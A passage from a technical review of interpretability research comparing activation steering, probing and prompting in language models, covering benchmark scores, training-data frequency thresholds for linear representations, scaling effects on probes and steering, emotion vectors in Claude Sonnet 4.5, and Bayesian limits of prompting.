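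Later methods have changed the ranking. The table gives scores for the two models at layer 20, using the newer results reported by Heyman and Vandeputte. LoReFT learns a low-rank edit to the activations and leaves the model's weights fixed, but Wu and colleagues group it with fine-tuning. HyperSteer uses a second network to generate a steering vector from a description of the concept. A-PSR is Heyman and Vandeputte's variable-strength method applied at every layer.

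| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | Not tested |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |

Sparse autoencoders also performed better when Arad and colleagues selected features by their effect on the output. The selected features were the best steering vectors at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B and reached about 91% of the best vector's score at layer 20. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply to AXBENCH, likewise argues that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines. In its experiments, the steering strength for each feature was chosen from 20 values, an adjustment that prompting does not offer.

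In a broader test, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two models and measured side effects on language quality, knowledge, mathematics, safety and bias. No form of activation steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. In one comparison on Gemma-2-2B, the steering method A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.31 points out of 2, while prompting raised it by 0.96. But A-PSR lowered the relevance of the answers by 0.48, compared with 0.11 for prompting. The overall comparison gives eleven measures of side effects equal weight, so a developer who cares about only a few of them might rank the methods differently.

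Steering with the difference of means scored poorly on the same concepts that the model expressed well when prompted, so most of these failures can't be due to missing concepts. A-PSR supports the same conclusion because it learns by imitating a prompt, which depends on the model already responding to one.

AXBENCH is badly suited to finding absent concepts. Its concepts are descriptions of features that sparse autoencoders found in Gemma's activations, so if the descriptions are accurate, the model represents all of them. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises the set as too fine-grained and not organised by subject or level. Fan and colleagues rejected it for similar reasons, giving "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems" as an example. A low score on a target like that may be due more to the description than to the model.

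### Evidence that a concept is really absent

A failed steering attempt is stronger evidence that a concept is missing if the method rarely fails on concepts the model has. Suppose a model lacks 10 of 100 concepts, and steering always fails on those 10. A method that also fails on half of the other 90, roughly as the fixed third token did for Davarmanesh and colleagues, produces 55 failures, of which 18% are due to missing concepts. A method that fails on 5% of the other 90 produces about 14 or 15 failures, of which 69% are due to missing concepts. If a prompt also independently fails on 10% of the concepts the model has, then 96% of the concepts that fail both tests are missing.

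In practice, the tests are not independent, because a vague definition, a poor set of examples or an unreliable judge could make all of them fail at once. The figure of 96% is therefore too high. Tests that fail for different reasons give stronger evidence than repeated attempts with the same method.

A developer can first test for the concept by prompting, which does not require finding a steering direction. If the model expresses the concept when a prompt merely names it, the concept is present, even if steering toward it works poorly. For example, models in training can express anger before a steering vector can make them do so. The developer should try several wordings and check whether the model can apply the concept to new cases as well as repeat its definition.

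Probes can look for a concept that the model represents but doesn't express. They need varied examples and controls for memorisation. Evidence that the concept is missing should include the failure of both linear and nonlinear probes at every layer. Steering should also fail across layers, token positions and strengths, using differences of means, trained vectors and variable-strength vectors. These failures should be under-steering, where the answers make sense but lack the concept, because over-steering can hide a concept that is there. The same procedure should also succeed on a comparable concept that the model is known to have, which would rule out a fault in the setup.

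Davarmanesh and colleagues, Fan and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues did not test concepts known to be missing, so their failure rates cannot show how well such a set of tests would detect a missing concept. Testing an invented concept that appears in no training text would check this directly. If the invented concept failed in the same way as the concept under study, while familiar concepts passed, the most likely explanation would be that the concept under study is missing.

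## How much training data does a concept need before a model represents it usably?

A language model is most likely to lack a concept that rarely appeared in its training data. How often a concept must appear depends on what the model has to do with it. Models can recall some facts after a few dozen appearances, but simple linear edits become reliable only for kinds of fact that appear about a thousand times or more. In experiments that varied the share of training data that showed a concept, more exposure made the concept easier to control, up to a point. Word counts have predicted very little for abstract concepts, such as a concise style.

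### A linear map from subject to object

To complete "The largest city in France is", a model has to get from France to Paris. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied facts of this kind, in which a relation (largest city) connects a subject (France) to an object (Paris). Many nonlinear layers lie between the subject's activation in the middle of the model and the final activation, from which the model predicts the object. For some relations, a single linear map does almost the same job:

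o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the subject's activation, o is the final activation, W is a matrix and b is a vector. The same W and b have to work for every subject in the relation. To find W, Merullo and colleagues measured how much each number in o changed when each number in s changed slightly, then averaged the results over eight examples. The vector b makes up the remaining difference.

They then tested the map by running it backwards. To make the model answer with a different object o′, they changed s by about W⁺(o′ − o), where W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W. The causality score is the share of these edits that switch the model's answer to o′.

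Suppose that France has the activation (1, 0, 5) and Japan has (0, 1, 7). The map for "largest city" doubles the first two numbers, ignores the third and adds (0, 1), so France gives (2, 1), which stands for Paris, and Japan gives (0, 3), which stands for Tokyo. Changing the answer for France to Tokyo means changing the output by (−2, 2). Inverting the map's doubling turns this into a change of (−1, 1, 0) to the activation, so France becomes (0, 1, 5). The model now gives Tokyo as France's largest city, but the third number, which might encode something else about France, is unchanged.

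A high causality score is therefore evidence of control, although each edit, unlike a steering vector, serves only one particular swap.

### Counting facts in the training data

Merullo and colleagues wanted to know how often each fact had appeared in a model's training data before the model formed a good map. They reconstructed the training batches of the open models OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, about 2 trillion tokens, and searched them for 10,488 subjects and objects. They counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence, the stretch of text that a model processes at once. For GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they counted co-occurrences within whole documents of its training corpus.

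The measurements of causality covered 24 relations and, for OLMo, eight checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects appeared together. The correlation was only 0.66 with subject frequency and 0.59 with object frequency, so it seems to matter more that the two appear together than that either is common.

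Merullo and colleagues call a relation nearly perfectly linear if its causality is above 0.9. Average causality exceeded 0.9 at about 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. The OLMo thresholds held throughout training, so a relation that reached the threshold early in training was already very likely to have a good linear map.

These thresholds are averages over all the pairs in a relation, so they don't show how often any single fact must appear in the training data. The model might handle a rarely mentioned country using a map it learned mostly from better-known ones. The thresholds are not strict minimums either. The paper's conclusion claims that relations below the threshold will not form such maps, but the abstract is worded more carefully and notes that good maps also form below it.

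### Largest cities and constellations

Countries and their largest cities appear together in a great deal of text. Of the five relations that Merullo and colleagues highlight, this relation had the best map at the end of training. They also cite earlier work in which a linear map approximated it for over 80% of countries.

The relation between a star and its constellation had the worst map of the five. Its subjects and objects appeared together only about 21 times on average in OLMo-7B's training data, and its causality was 44%. Yet the model named the right constellation for 84% of the stars when the prompt included five worked examples. The model clearly had most of this knowledge, but the linear edit often failed to bring it out.

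Such large gaps are unusual. Accuracy far exceeded causality in only one other relation, the one between products and the companies that make them, which was also rare in the training data. In the final model, accuracy and causality differed by 11 percentage points on average.

A model can also form a good linear map for a relation before it can reliably answer questions about that relation. At one point in OLMo's training, the food-country relation had a causality of 65%, but the model answered only 42% of the questions correctly. Merullo and colleagues also found that they could compute the map's matrix, W, about as well from examples the model got wrong as from examples it got right. A linear map returns an object for any subject, including one that doesn't exist. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the linearity of a relation predicts how often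 models make up answers about invented subjects.

Whether a relation counts as linear also depends on the definition. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) contrasts a strict definition, which requires the map to reproduce part of the activation, with a weaker one based only on the model's top answer. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) cites evidence that linearity varies between layers and between phrasings of the same relation.

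Merullo and colleagues do not claim that frequency causes linear maps to form, because testing this would have required training new models on altered data. Common relations may be easier to represent for other reasons, such as clearer or more consistent answers. The results from early checkpoints make it less likely that the correlation simply reflects longer training. But the relations that pass the threshold early are the ones common throughout training, so they could also be the easiest to learn.

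### When steering starts to work

Facts are a special case, because developers more often want to control something like tone or emotion. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) studied six emotions at successive checkpoints of Crystal, a 7-billion-parameter model. They wrote pairs of short scenarios, using, for example, someone pushing into a queue for anger and an old photograph of a lost friend for sadness. They recorded the activation at the end of each scenario and took the difference within each pair. The steering vector was the direction along which these differences varied most. ChatGPT then rated how strongly the steered replies showed the emotion.

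Steering towards anger had no noticeable effect until about 68% of the way through pretraining, when the effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable fairly early. Sadness, surprise and disgust came later, and their results were still inconclusive at the end. The model could express anger in response to a prompt well before the steering vector worked. The study concludes that this kind of steering works only when the model represents an emotion in a way that is linearly separable from other emotions.

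The steering vectors became less noisy during training. Before pretraining was 48% complete, the anger vector looked like noise in every layer. On tests of reasoning and reading comprehension, steering towards correct answers lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at later ones. On two of the four tests, the gain appeared only at the final checkpoint.

She and colleagues lightly fine-tuned every checkpoint before steering it, because the original checkpoints rarely gave sensible replies. For example, one answered an insult with a notice about a band's new album. The fine-tuning used a tenth of the dialogue data from Crystal's chat version and raised accuracy on a science test by at most 2.7 percentage points, so it probably added little knowledge, but it may still have affected how readily each checkpoint expressed anger. The main results come from one model family, although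 a second model, Amber, showed a similar rise in how well its activations aligned with the emotion vectors.

Steering worked much earlier in another model. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used difference-of-means vectors to steer 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, without fine-tuning, towards being evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous. The first effective vectors appeared after only 0.22% of pretraining. The evil vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. In Apertus-8B, vectors already worked at the earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining, and humour was easier to steer than in OLMo-3-7B.

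Steering strength may explain part of the disagreement. She et al. added their vectors at the same strength at every checkpoint. Moskvoretskii et al. scaled each vector to the typical length of the activations, because that length changed substantially during pretraining. A fixed strength might therefore be too weak at one checkpoint and too strong at another. The standard of success also matters. In one of Moskvoretskii et al.'s comparisons, steering raised the average evil score from 1.5 to only 12.7 out of 100, which is a statistically clear effect but much less control than most developers would want.

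The early start is consistent with the finding that prompting works before steering. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built their vectors from text in which the model showed the trait when prompted, so they could not have detected steering before prompting worked. In both studies, different concepts become steerable at different times. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that common and simple traits come first, but leave the question of which training data produce them to future work.

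### Adding more of a concept on purpose

Researchers have to train otherwise similar models on different amounts of data containing a concept to test whether exposure improves control. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They first trained tiny transformers that had to store 12 features in activations of 4 numbers, and made some features rarer than others. The rare features' directions overlapped more with those of other features, and the overlap shrank as the researchers added more examples. Steering towards a rare feature is therefore more likely to change other features too.

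They then trained versions of OLMo-1B on the same clean web text plus text from 4chan, a largely unmoderated forum. The 4chan text made up 0 to 25% of the total. Toxicity probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model with 25% than in the model with none, and the 25% model also had more attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention in each layer) that specialised in toxicity.

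Li and colleagues steered the models toward less toxic text by changing the outputs of 30 attention heads. The table gives the toxicity of the models' text on one test, from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

| Method | No forum text | 10% forum text |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 |
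| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model that had seen more toxic text was more toxic by default, but both steering and prompting reduced its toxicity further than the other model's. Weak steering gives the fairest comparison, because it left the two models about equally good at predicting ordinary text (a loss of 2.63 for the model trained without forum text and 2.65 for the one trained with it). Strong steering raised the loss more for the model trained with forum text, to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the other.

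When forum text made up more than 10% of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again, though they remained less toxic than the steered model trained only on clean text. The forum also has its own slang and topics, so adding its text changed more than the amount of toxicity in the training data. A concept that appears in a tenth of all training text is not rare, so the experiment cannot show how much data a specialist concept would need.

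### How often a model must see a rare fact

Researchers can control exposure more precisely with invented facts, which appear nowhere else in the training data. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into a billion tokens of web text and trained a 42.5-million-parameter model on the result. Each biography appeared between 1 and 256 times. The model rarely learned facts it had seen eight times or fewer, and most of the improvement came between about 10 and 100 exposures. This is consistent with the 21 co-occurrences of stars and constellations, although OLMo-7B is a much larger model.

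The number of exposures required also depends on how the model is trained. Lu and Zhang repeated the training in a 4-bit number format, which is less precise but uses fewer computing resources. The model then needed 1.52 times as many exposures to recall the same facts, while its loss on ordinary text rose by only about 2%. A developer who looked only at the loss could miss how much harder rare facts had become to learn.

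*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports slower learning in a model with 360 million parameters, whose accuracy on multiple-choice questions about invented facts rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

A model that is too small for everything in its training data can fail to learn a fact even after thousands of exposures. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained a 70-million-parameter model on a mixture that was 20% biographies of 320,000 invented people. After the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times, its recall was still near zero. Recall began to climb when biographies made up more than 30% of the mixture. The dataset covered 16 times as many people as Lu and Zhang's, but the model had less than twice as many parameters, which probably explains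 why so many exposures were not enough.

Gu and colleagues explain the sudden change by treating the model as having a fixed amount of storage. Storing a fact reduces the model's total error in proportion to how often the fact comes up. The same storage could instead help the model predict ordinary text, so the best use of it is to learn the fact only if its frequency f exceeds a threshold:

f > f_threshold, where f_threshold is proportional to 1/M^(α+1)

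Here M is the model's capacity and α describes how quickly its error on ordinary text falls as capacity grows. In a larger model, using a little more capacity on ordinary text reduces error less, so the model can use that capacity to learn rarer facts instead. In a test with 10,000 biographies of varying frequency, the threshold fell with model size at close to the predicted rate.

The theory implies that removing some facts from the training data can help a model learn more facts in total, because each remaining fact appears more often. Gu and colleagues confirmed this with a 410-million-parameter model and 1.28 million biographies. The model recalled almost nothing when trained on the full set. When they kept half of the biographies and repeated them more often, it recalled 37% of the facts in the full set. When they kept 62.5%, recall was near zero again.

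Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold when they trained models to calculate the slope of a line between two points, so the effect is not limited to memorising facts. They measured whether models answered correctly, but did not test whether the models could be steered. Their results also make it unlikely that any single number of exposures is enough in every case. The threshold that Merullo and colleagues found was a number of co-occurrences, which a model could reach slowly over a long training run. In Gu and colleagues' theory, learning depends on a fact's share of the training data, so a model may never learn a rare fact however long it trains.

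### Concepts that are hard to count

Developers often want to control concepts that have no clear subject and object. When Merullo and colleagues extended their analysis to eight commonsense relations, the correlation between frequency and causality fell to 0.42. For one of these relations, which matches tasks to the people who do them, counts can be too low because a writer can explain what a historian does without using the phrase "researching history". Counts can also be too high, since a writer may mention both France and Paris without discussing city size.

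For broader concepts, word frequency and usability may be unrelated. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,270 criteria for judging text, such as whether the wording is concise. One model labelled texts by a criterion, and another read the labelled texts and wrote a rule to explain the labels. The researchers then checked whether the rule produced the same labels on new texts, and estimated how capable models had to be for this to work.

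Spangher and colleagues found almost no relationship between how common the words in a criterion's name are and how capable a model must be to use it (a correlation of 0.033, not significantly different from zero). For example, "active voice" consists of common words, but only fairly capable models could convey it. Word frequency is a poor measure of exposure to a concept, because "active" and "voice" usually appear in texts that have nothing to do with grammar, so exposure may still make a concept easier to use.

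Most developers of leading models do not disclose their training data, so outsiders have to estimate exposure from public text. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) cautions that such estimates can show associations but do not measure what a particular model was trained on. Merullo and colleagues tried to infer exposure from the model itself. They trained a predictor on the quality of OLMo's linear maps and used it to estimate how often individual objects appeared in GPT-J's training data. The estimates were within a factor of ten for 65% of objects, compared with 42% for a predictor based on the model's probabilities and accuracy. The predictor did badly on the constellation Boötes, estimating almost a million appearances from its link to the star Arcturus when the actual count was 2,817.

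## Do larger models separate concepts better?

Within a model family, probes can usually read concepts more easily in larger models. Larger models are not consistently easier to steer, and some apparent differences arise because researchers steered every model at the same strength. Comparisons between wide and narrow models also need care, because a probe that reads thousands of numbers can separate almost any small set of texts, even with random labels.

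### Five sizes of one model

The cleanest comparison that includes steering is Billa's test of five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The research group EleutherAI trained all five on the same text in the same order. Billa used 23 of the two-answer concept families described earlier, such as Europe and Asia, and applied the same logit-lens diagnostic.

| Parameters | Mean peak logit-lens accuracy | Families with accuracy above 0.1 | Mean steering effect | Correlation between accuracy and steering |
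|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.055 | 5 of 23 | 0.011 | 0.42 |
| 410 million | 0.075 | 6 of 23 | 0.038 | 0.71 |
| 1 billion | 0.087 | 7 of 23 | 0.022 | 0.68 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.111 | 9 of 23 | 0.030 | 0.86 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.118 | 9 of 23 | 0.037 | 0.86 |

Logit-lens accuracy roughly doubled as models grew, but improved little beyond 2.8 billion parameters. Billa calls a family "steerable" if its accuracy exceeds 0.1, so the rise from 5 to 9 steerable concepts reflects the same accuracy gain and does not measure successful steering.

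The measured steering effect was 3.4 times as large in the biggest model as in the smallest, but the whole increase came between 160 and 410 million parameters. From 410 million to 6.9 billion, logit-lens accuracy rose by more than half while steering did not improve.

The logit lens rarely finds the right token on prompts that a model gets wrong, so some of the rise in accuracy may come from larger models storing more of the answers. The lower frequency thresholds in the larger OLMo model fit this explanation, but they would also fit larger models storing the same facts in a more usable form.

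### How probe error falls with size

Wu and Wei provide stronger evidence about reading, though they did not test steering. They trained probes on 20 models from five families and tested each probe on 36,000 examples that it had not seen. With a million labels, the error on true and false statements followed a power law:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

Here E is 1 − AUROC and N is the number of parameters in billions. For the Qwen2.5 family, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22, so each doubling in size multiplied the error by 2^(−0.22), or about 0.86.

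The same formula fitted the other families, but the rates differed widely. Each doubling in size multiplied the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5, 0.79 in Gemma-4, 0.89 in OLMo-3 and 0.93 in Ministral-3. Halving the error would take a model about six times as large at the Qwen3.5 rate and several hundred times as large at the Ministral-3 rate. The OLMo-3 rate comes from only two models, so the formula was bound to fit. Larger models had lower error in every family, but parameter count is a poor guide to how two models from different families will compare.

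The statements Wu and Wei used concern fairly obscure facts, such as which branch of the military a particular person served in, and larger models are more likely to have learned them. But error also fell with model size on their five other tasks. One of these, distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones that share most of their words, depends less on obscure knowledge.

The benefit of size also depends on the concept. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained probes on 60 models to predict problem difficulty in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*. The correlation between predicted and actual difficulty rose from 0.82 to 0.89 as models grew for competition mathematics, where difficulty was based on human results. The best correlation was only 0.58 for school mathematics, where difficulty was based on how often language models succeeded, and size explained just 12% of the variation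 in the remaining gap to a perfect correlation.

Even the first trend may be partly an artefact, because Lugoloobi and Russell used each model's best score across all its layers and several token positions. Larger models generally have more layers, so they have more chances of a high score.

Not every concept becomes gradually easier to separate as models grow. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used probes to read an association set up in the prompt. Probe accuracy stayed near chance in models with 160 and 410 million parameters. It reached 65 to 71% in models with a billion or more, with little difference among them.

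### Emotion probes and model width

Larger models usually have wider activations, meaning that each activation contains more numbers. In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) argue that this extra width itself makes concepts easier to separate. They trained linear probes to tell positive emotional situations, such as an invitation from a crush, from negative ones, such as a friend failing to turn up. The probes read the last token at the last layer. On emotions held out from training, they were clearly more accurate in models with more than about 2,000 dimensions than in narrower ones.

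Teo and colleagues conclude that a model needs a sufficiently large activation space to represent abstract concepts linearly. But their models come from different families, so training data and parameter count change along with width. For example, GPT-2 XL (2019) has 1,600 dimensions, while Llama 2 7B (2023) has 4,096. Llama 2 7B also has more than four times as many parameters and was trained on far more text. Any of these differences could explain the higher accuracy.

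The Pythia models allow a partial test for a threshold near 2,000 dimensions, because their width doubles from 1,024 dimensions at 410 million parameters to 2,048 at a billion. The probes for associations in the prompt improved sharply at this step, but Billa's mean logit-lens accuracy rose by only 0.012, less than at the steps just before and after. Any such threshold therefore does not apply to every concept. Width and parameter count also change together in Pythia, so separating their effects would require training models with equal parameter counts but different widths on the same data.

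Other evidence suggests that emotion can be linearly readable in a much smaller space. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used static word vectors, which give each word the same 300 numbers wherever it appears. He averaged these vectors over short stories that conveyed one of 12 emotions without naming it. A difference-of-means direction for each emotion distinguished its stories from the others with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. Teo and colleagues used a different task, but this result makes a general minimum of 2,000 dimensions implausible. The narrower models probably did worse for some other reason, such as weaker training.

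The result also makes successful emotion probes less impressive. Stories about grief share vocabulary even when the word "grief" is missing, and a probe on a language model can use that vocabulary too. Barenholtz argues that a successful probe cannot rule out that language models have only these word associations, but does not claim that this is all they have.

### Why wide models look separable

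Even a concept that does not exist can look linearly separable if the activations have enough dimensions. In a plane, a straight line can separate two labels on any three points, however the labels are assigned, as long as the points are not all on one line. With four points this is not always possible. For example, no straight line separates the labels if two opposite corners of a square have one label and the other two corners have the other.

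In d dimensions, a flat boundary can produce every possible two-class labelling of d + 1 points, provided they don't all lie on one hyperplane. If activations from d + 1 unrelated texts meet this condition, a linear probe can therefore classify all of them correctly, even if coin tosses decide the labels.

With more points, perfect separation becomes a matter of chance. For n points with random labels, a classical counting formula due to Thomas Cover gives the probability as

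P = 2^(1−n) · Σ C(n−1, k), summed over k from 0 to d

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. The table applies this to the widths of the Pythia models and 3,000 texts with coin-toss labels.

| Model | Width | Number of texts that are always separable | Chance of separating 3,000 texts perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 769 | Practically 0% |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 1,025 | Practically 0% |
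| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 2,049 | Practically 100% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 2,561 | Practically 100% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,097 | 100% |

The apparent threshold at around 2,000 dimensions depends on the number of examples. With 30,000 texts instead of these 3,000, none of the models would separate the labels. Every probe would also get about 500 of 1,000 new texts right, so the results on the 3,000 texts don't show that the concept becomes linear at that size.

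Teo and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their probes on held-out emotions. Billa uses the same problem to explain why probes on Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, were accurate but failed to steer the model. But those probes were also tested on prompts left out of their training, and having many dimensions does not by itself produce correct answers on such prompts. The uneven classes noted earlier are a more likely cause of the probes' accuracy.

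Even with held-out examples, a task that is too easy cannot show whether one model separates concepts better than another. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), probes had a median accuracy of 65% on an untrained model and 99.8% on the same model early in training. Accuracy then barely changed for the rest of training, so it could not show whether the model's representations were still improving. Comparisons between model sizes have the same problem. *The Pain Axis* (2026) found directions that separated descriptions of pain from matched controls in every model tested, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. Barenholtz's static vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88 on the same kind of sentences, so the task leaves little room for larger models to do better.

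Wu and Wei created new datasets partly for this reason. Probes were already close to perfect on some public datasets after 32 labels. Barenholtz also suggests removing the advantage of width by reducing all the activations to the same number of dimensions before training the probes. He used the 300 directions along which the training activations varied most.

### Size and steering

The signal-to-noise ratio does not predict steering better in larger models. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. From the smaller model to the larger, the linear correlation between the ratio and steerability went from 0.81 to 0.77 in Qwen 3 (4 and 14 billion parameters), from 0.81 to 0.82 in Gemma 3, and from 0.75 to 0.69 in Llama. The rank correlation was lower in the larger model in all three families. In Pythia, by contrast, the logit lens became a better predictor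 as model size increased.

These correlations compare behaviours within one model. Bhattarai and Alhanai do not report average ratios by size, so the correlations do not show whether the larger model separated the behaviours more clearly or was easier to steer.

Larger models were harder to steer in a direct comparison of three Llama 2 chat models. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, used differences of means to change how often the models chose to refuse in multiple-choice questions. The fitted peak effect was about 0.21 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.09 for the 13-billion and 0.08 for the 70-billion. The curve relating effect to model size has three adjustable constants and was fitted to only three models, so its good fit is not evidence of a general law. The study also covers only refusal, which the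 developers had deliberately trained into these models.

Ali and colleagues suggest that the additional computation in a larger model overwhelms the steering vector's effect. But they varied only the layer and direction of steering, not its strength, and a larger model may just need stronger steering.

In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) steered the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models at a range of strengths. Averaged over several personality traits and safety-related behaviours, the peak effect was the same in both models. Steering increased the target behaviour up to a strength of 2 in the smaller model and up to 6 in the larger one. Comparing the models only at a strength of 1 would have made the larger one look less steerable.

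The larger model also stayed coherent at higher strengths, which Hao and colleagues present as evidence that steering damages larger models less. Their results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, contradict this. At a strength of 2, with vectors from 89 examples, the smaller model's score rose by 3.7% and the larger model's fell by 8.4%. Steering had no clear benefit in either model on new questions written to resemble real use, so the larger size did not make the vectors generalise.

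Other ways of intervening without training also show no reliable gain from size. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families and found large differences between them. One of the methods tested, DoLa, favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. It raised accuracy on a test of truthfulness from 26% to 32% in the original Llama 7B, made no difference in Llama 3 70B and lowered accuracy from 44% to 39% in Qwen 2 72B. DoLa does not add a concept's direction to the activations, so this is only indirect evidence about steering vectors.

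The drawbacks of steering can also change with model size. *Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024) reports that larger models more often replied that they had no comment when steered towards truthful answers. Adding worked examples to the prompt largely solved this, and combining the examples with steering improved truthfulness in models from 7 to 65 billion parameters.

### Emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

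Most of these experiments used open models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The most detailed evidence from a frontier model comes from Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for linear directions for 171 emotion concepts, including "blissful", "desperate" and "hostile".

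The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They then removed the directions that accounted for half of the variation in activations on emotionally neutral text, which reduced the influence of unrelated features. Under the logit lens, the highest-scoring tokens for each resulting vector generally matched its emotion. For "sad", they included "grief", "tears" and "lonely".

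The vectors also responded to meaning when the wording barely changed. In one test, a user reported taking a painkiller, and the readings changed as the stated dose rose from safe to dangerous. Shared vocabulary could explain much of the success of emotion probes on stories, but it is a less convincing explanation for this result.

To test control, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose one activity from each pair and turned its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They then steered the activations for half of the activities, with vectors half as long as a typical activation. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303.

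Across the 35 emotions used for steering, the more closely an emotion's reading had tracked the model's original preferences, the more steering with that emotion changed them (a correlation of 0.85). These results are not 35 independent successes, because the researchers chose emotions from both ends of the range, and a single distinction between pleasant and unpleasant could account for much of the correlation.

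The study shows that linear directions in a frontier model can be both read and used for control. Billa cites an earlier case in which Anthropic amplified a sparse autoencoder feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Neither case shows that scale made the concepts easier to steer. Anthropic has not disclosed the size of Sonnet 4.5, and Sofroniew and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on a smaller Claude model.

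Studies have therefore shown that probe error falls with size within several open families, up to 72 billion parameters, but have not shown this in frontier models. The only evidence for the supposed threshold at 2,000 dimensions comes from comparing models across families. It is still unclear whether steering gets better or worse with size within a family. Emotions are among the most common subjects in human writing, so success with them is weak evidence of success with a specialist concept that appears rarely in the training data. Outside researchers generally cannot test such a concept at several sizes of a frontier model because they lack access to the activations.

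## What can prompting not do, however good the prompt?

A prompt can make a language model select skills it already has and, to some extent, combine them. It generally cannot give the model a skill it didn't learn in training. For some very simple tasks, researchers have proved that no prompt works, although a small change to the weights does. These proofs concern idealised or tiny models, so they don't show how much a large model can do with a new definition or fact supplied in the prompt.

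### A prompt as evidence about the task

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, start from what pretraining rewards. Suppose that the training text comes from many different tasks, and that the model never learns directly which task produced a given text. The best strategy is then to consider every task, weight it by how well it explains the text so far, and average the predictions:

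P(next token | text) = Σ P(next token | text, τ) · P(τ | text)

Here τ is a task, and the sum runs over all the tasks in the training data. Before the model has read anything, a task's weight P(τ) is its share of the training data. A prompt changes the weights by Bayes's rule:

P(τ | prompt) is proportional to P(prompt | τ) · P(τ)

If a task starts with a weight of zero, its weight stays at zero whatever the prompt contains. Bigelow and colleagues also treat prompts as evidence, but Genewein and colleagues use the idea to work out how good the best possible prompt can be.

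There may be no near-perfect prompt for a mixture of tasks, where the model should start with its probability spread over several specific tasks and shift it to one as evidence arrives. Prompts usually narrow the range of likely tasks, and they often can't leave the probability split between two separate ones. A near-perfect prompt does exist for a single task that had some probability in training, because a long enough text typical of that task will shift almost all the probability onto it.

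Prompting can also fail if the task is substantially new, meaning it requires behaviour unlike anything in the training mixture. An exact case the model never saw isn't necessarily substantially new. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell which tasks are substantially new for a frontier model, because nobody knows its training mixture in this form and it can carry out sophisticated procedures described in a prompt.

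### Coins with one bias or two

Genewein and colleagues illustrate both the possibility and the limit with coins. They train a model on sequences of flips, each from a coin whose probability of heads, or bias, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After h heads in n flips, the best forecast for the next flip is

P(heads) = (h + 1) / (n + 2)

After eight heads in ten flips, the forecast for heads is 9/12, or 0.75. This is below the observed share of 0.8 because the model's prior gave equal weight to all biases.

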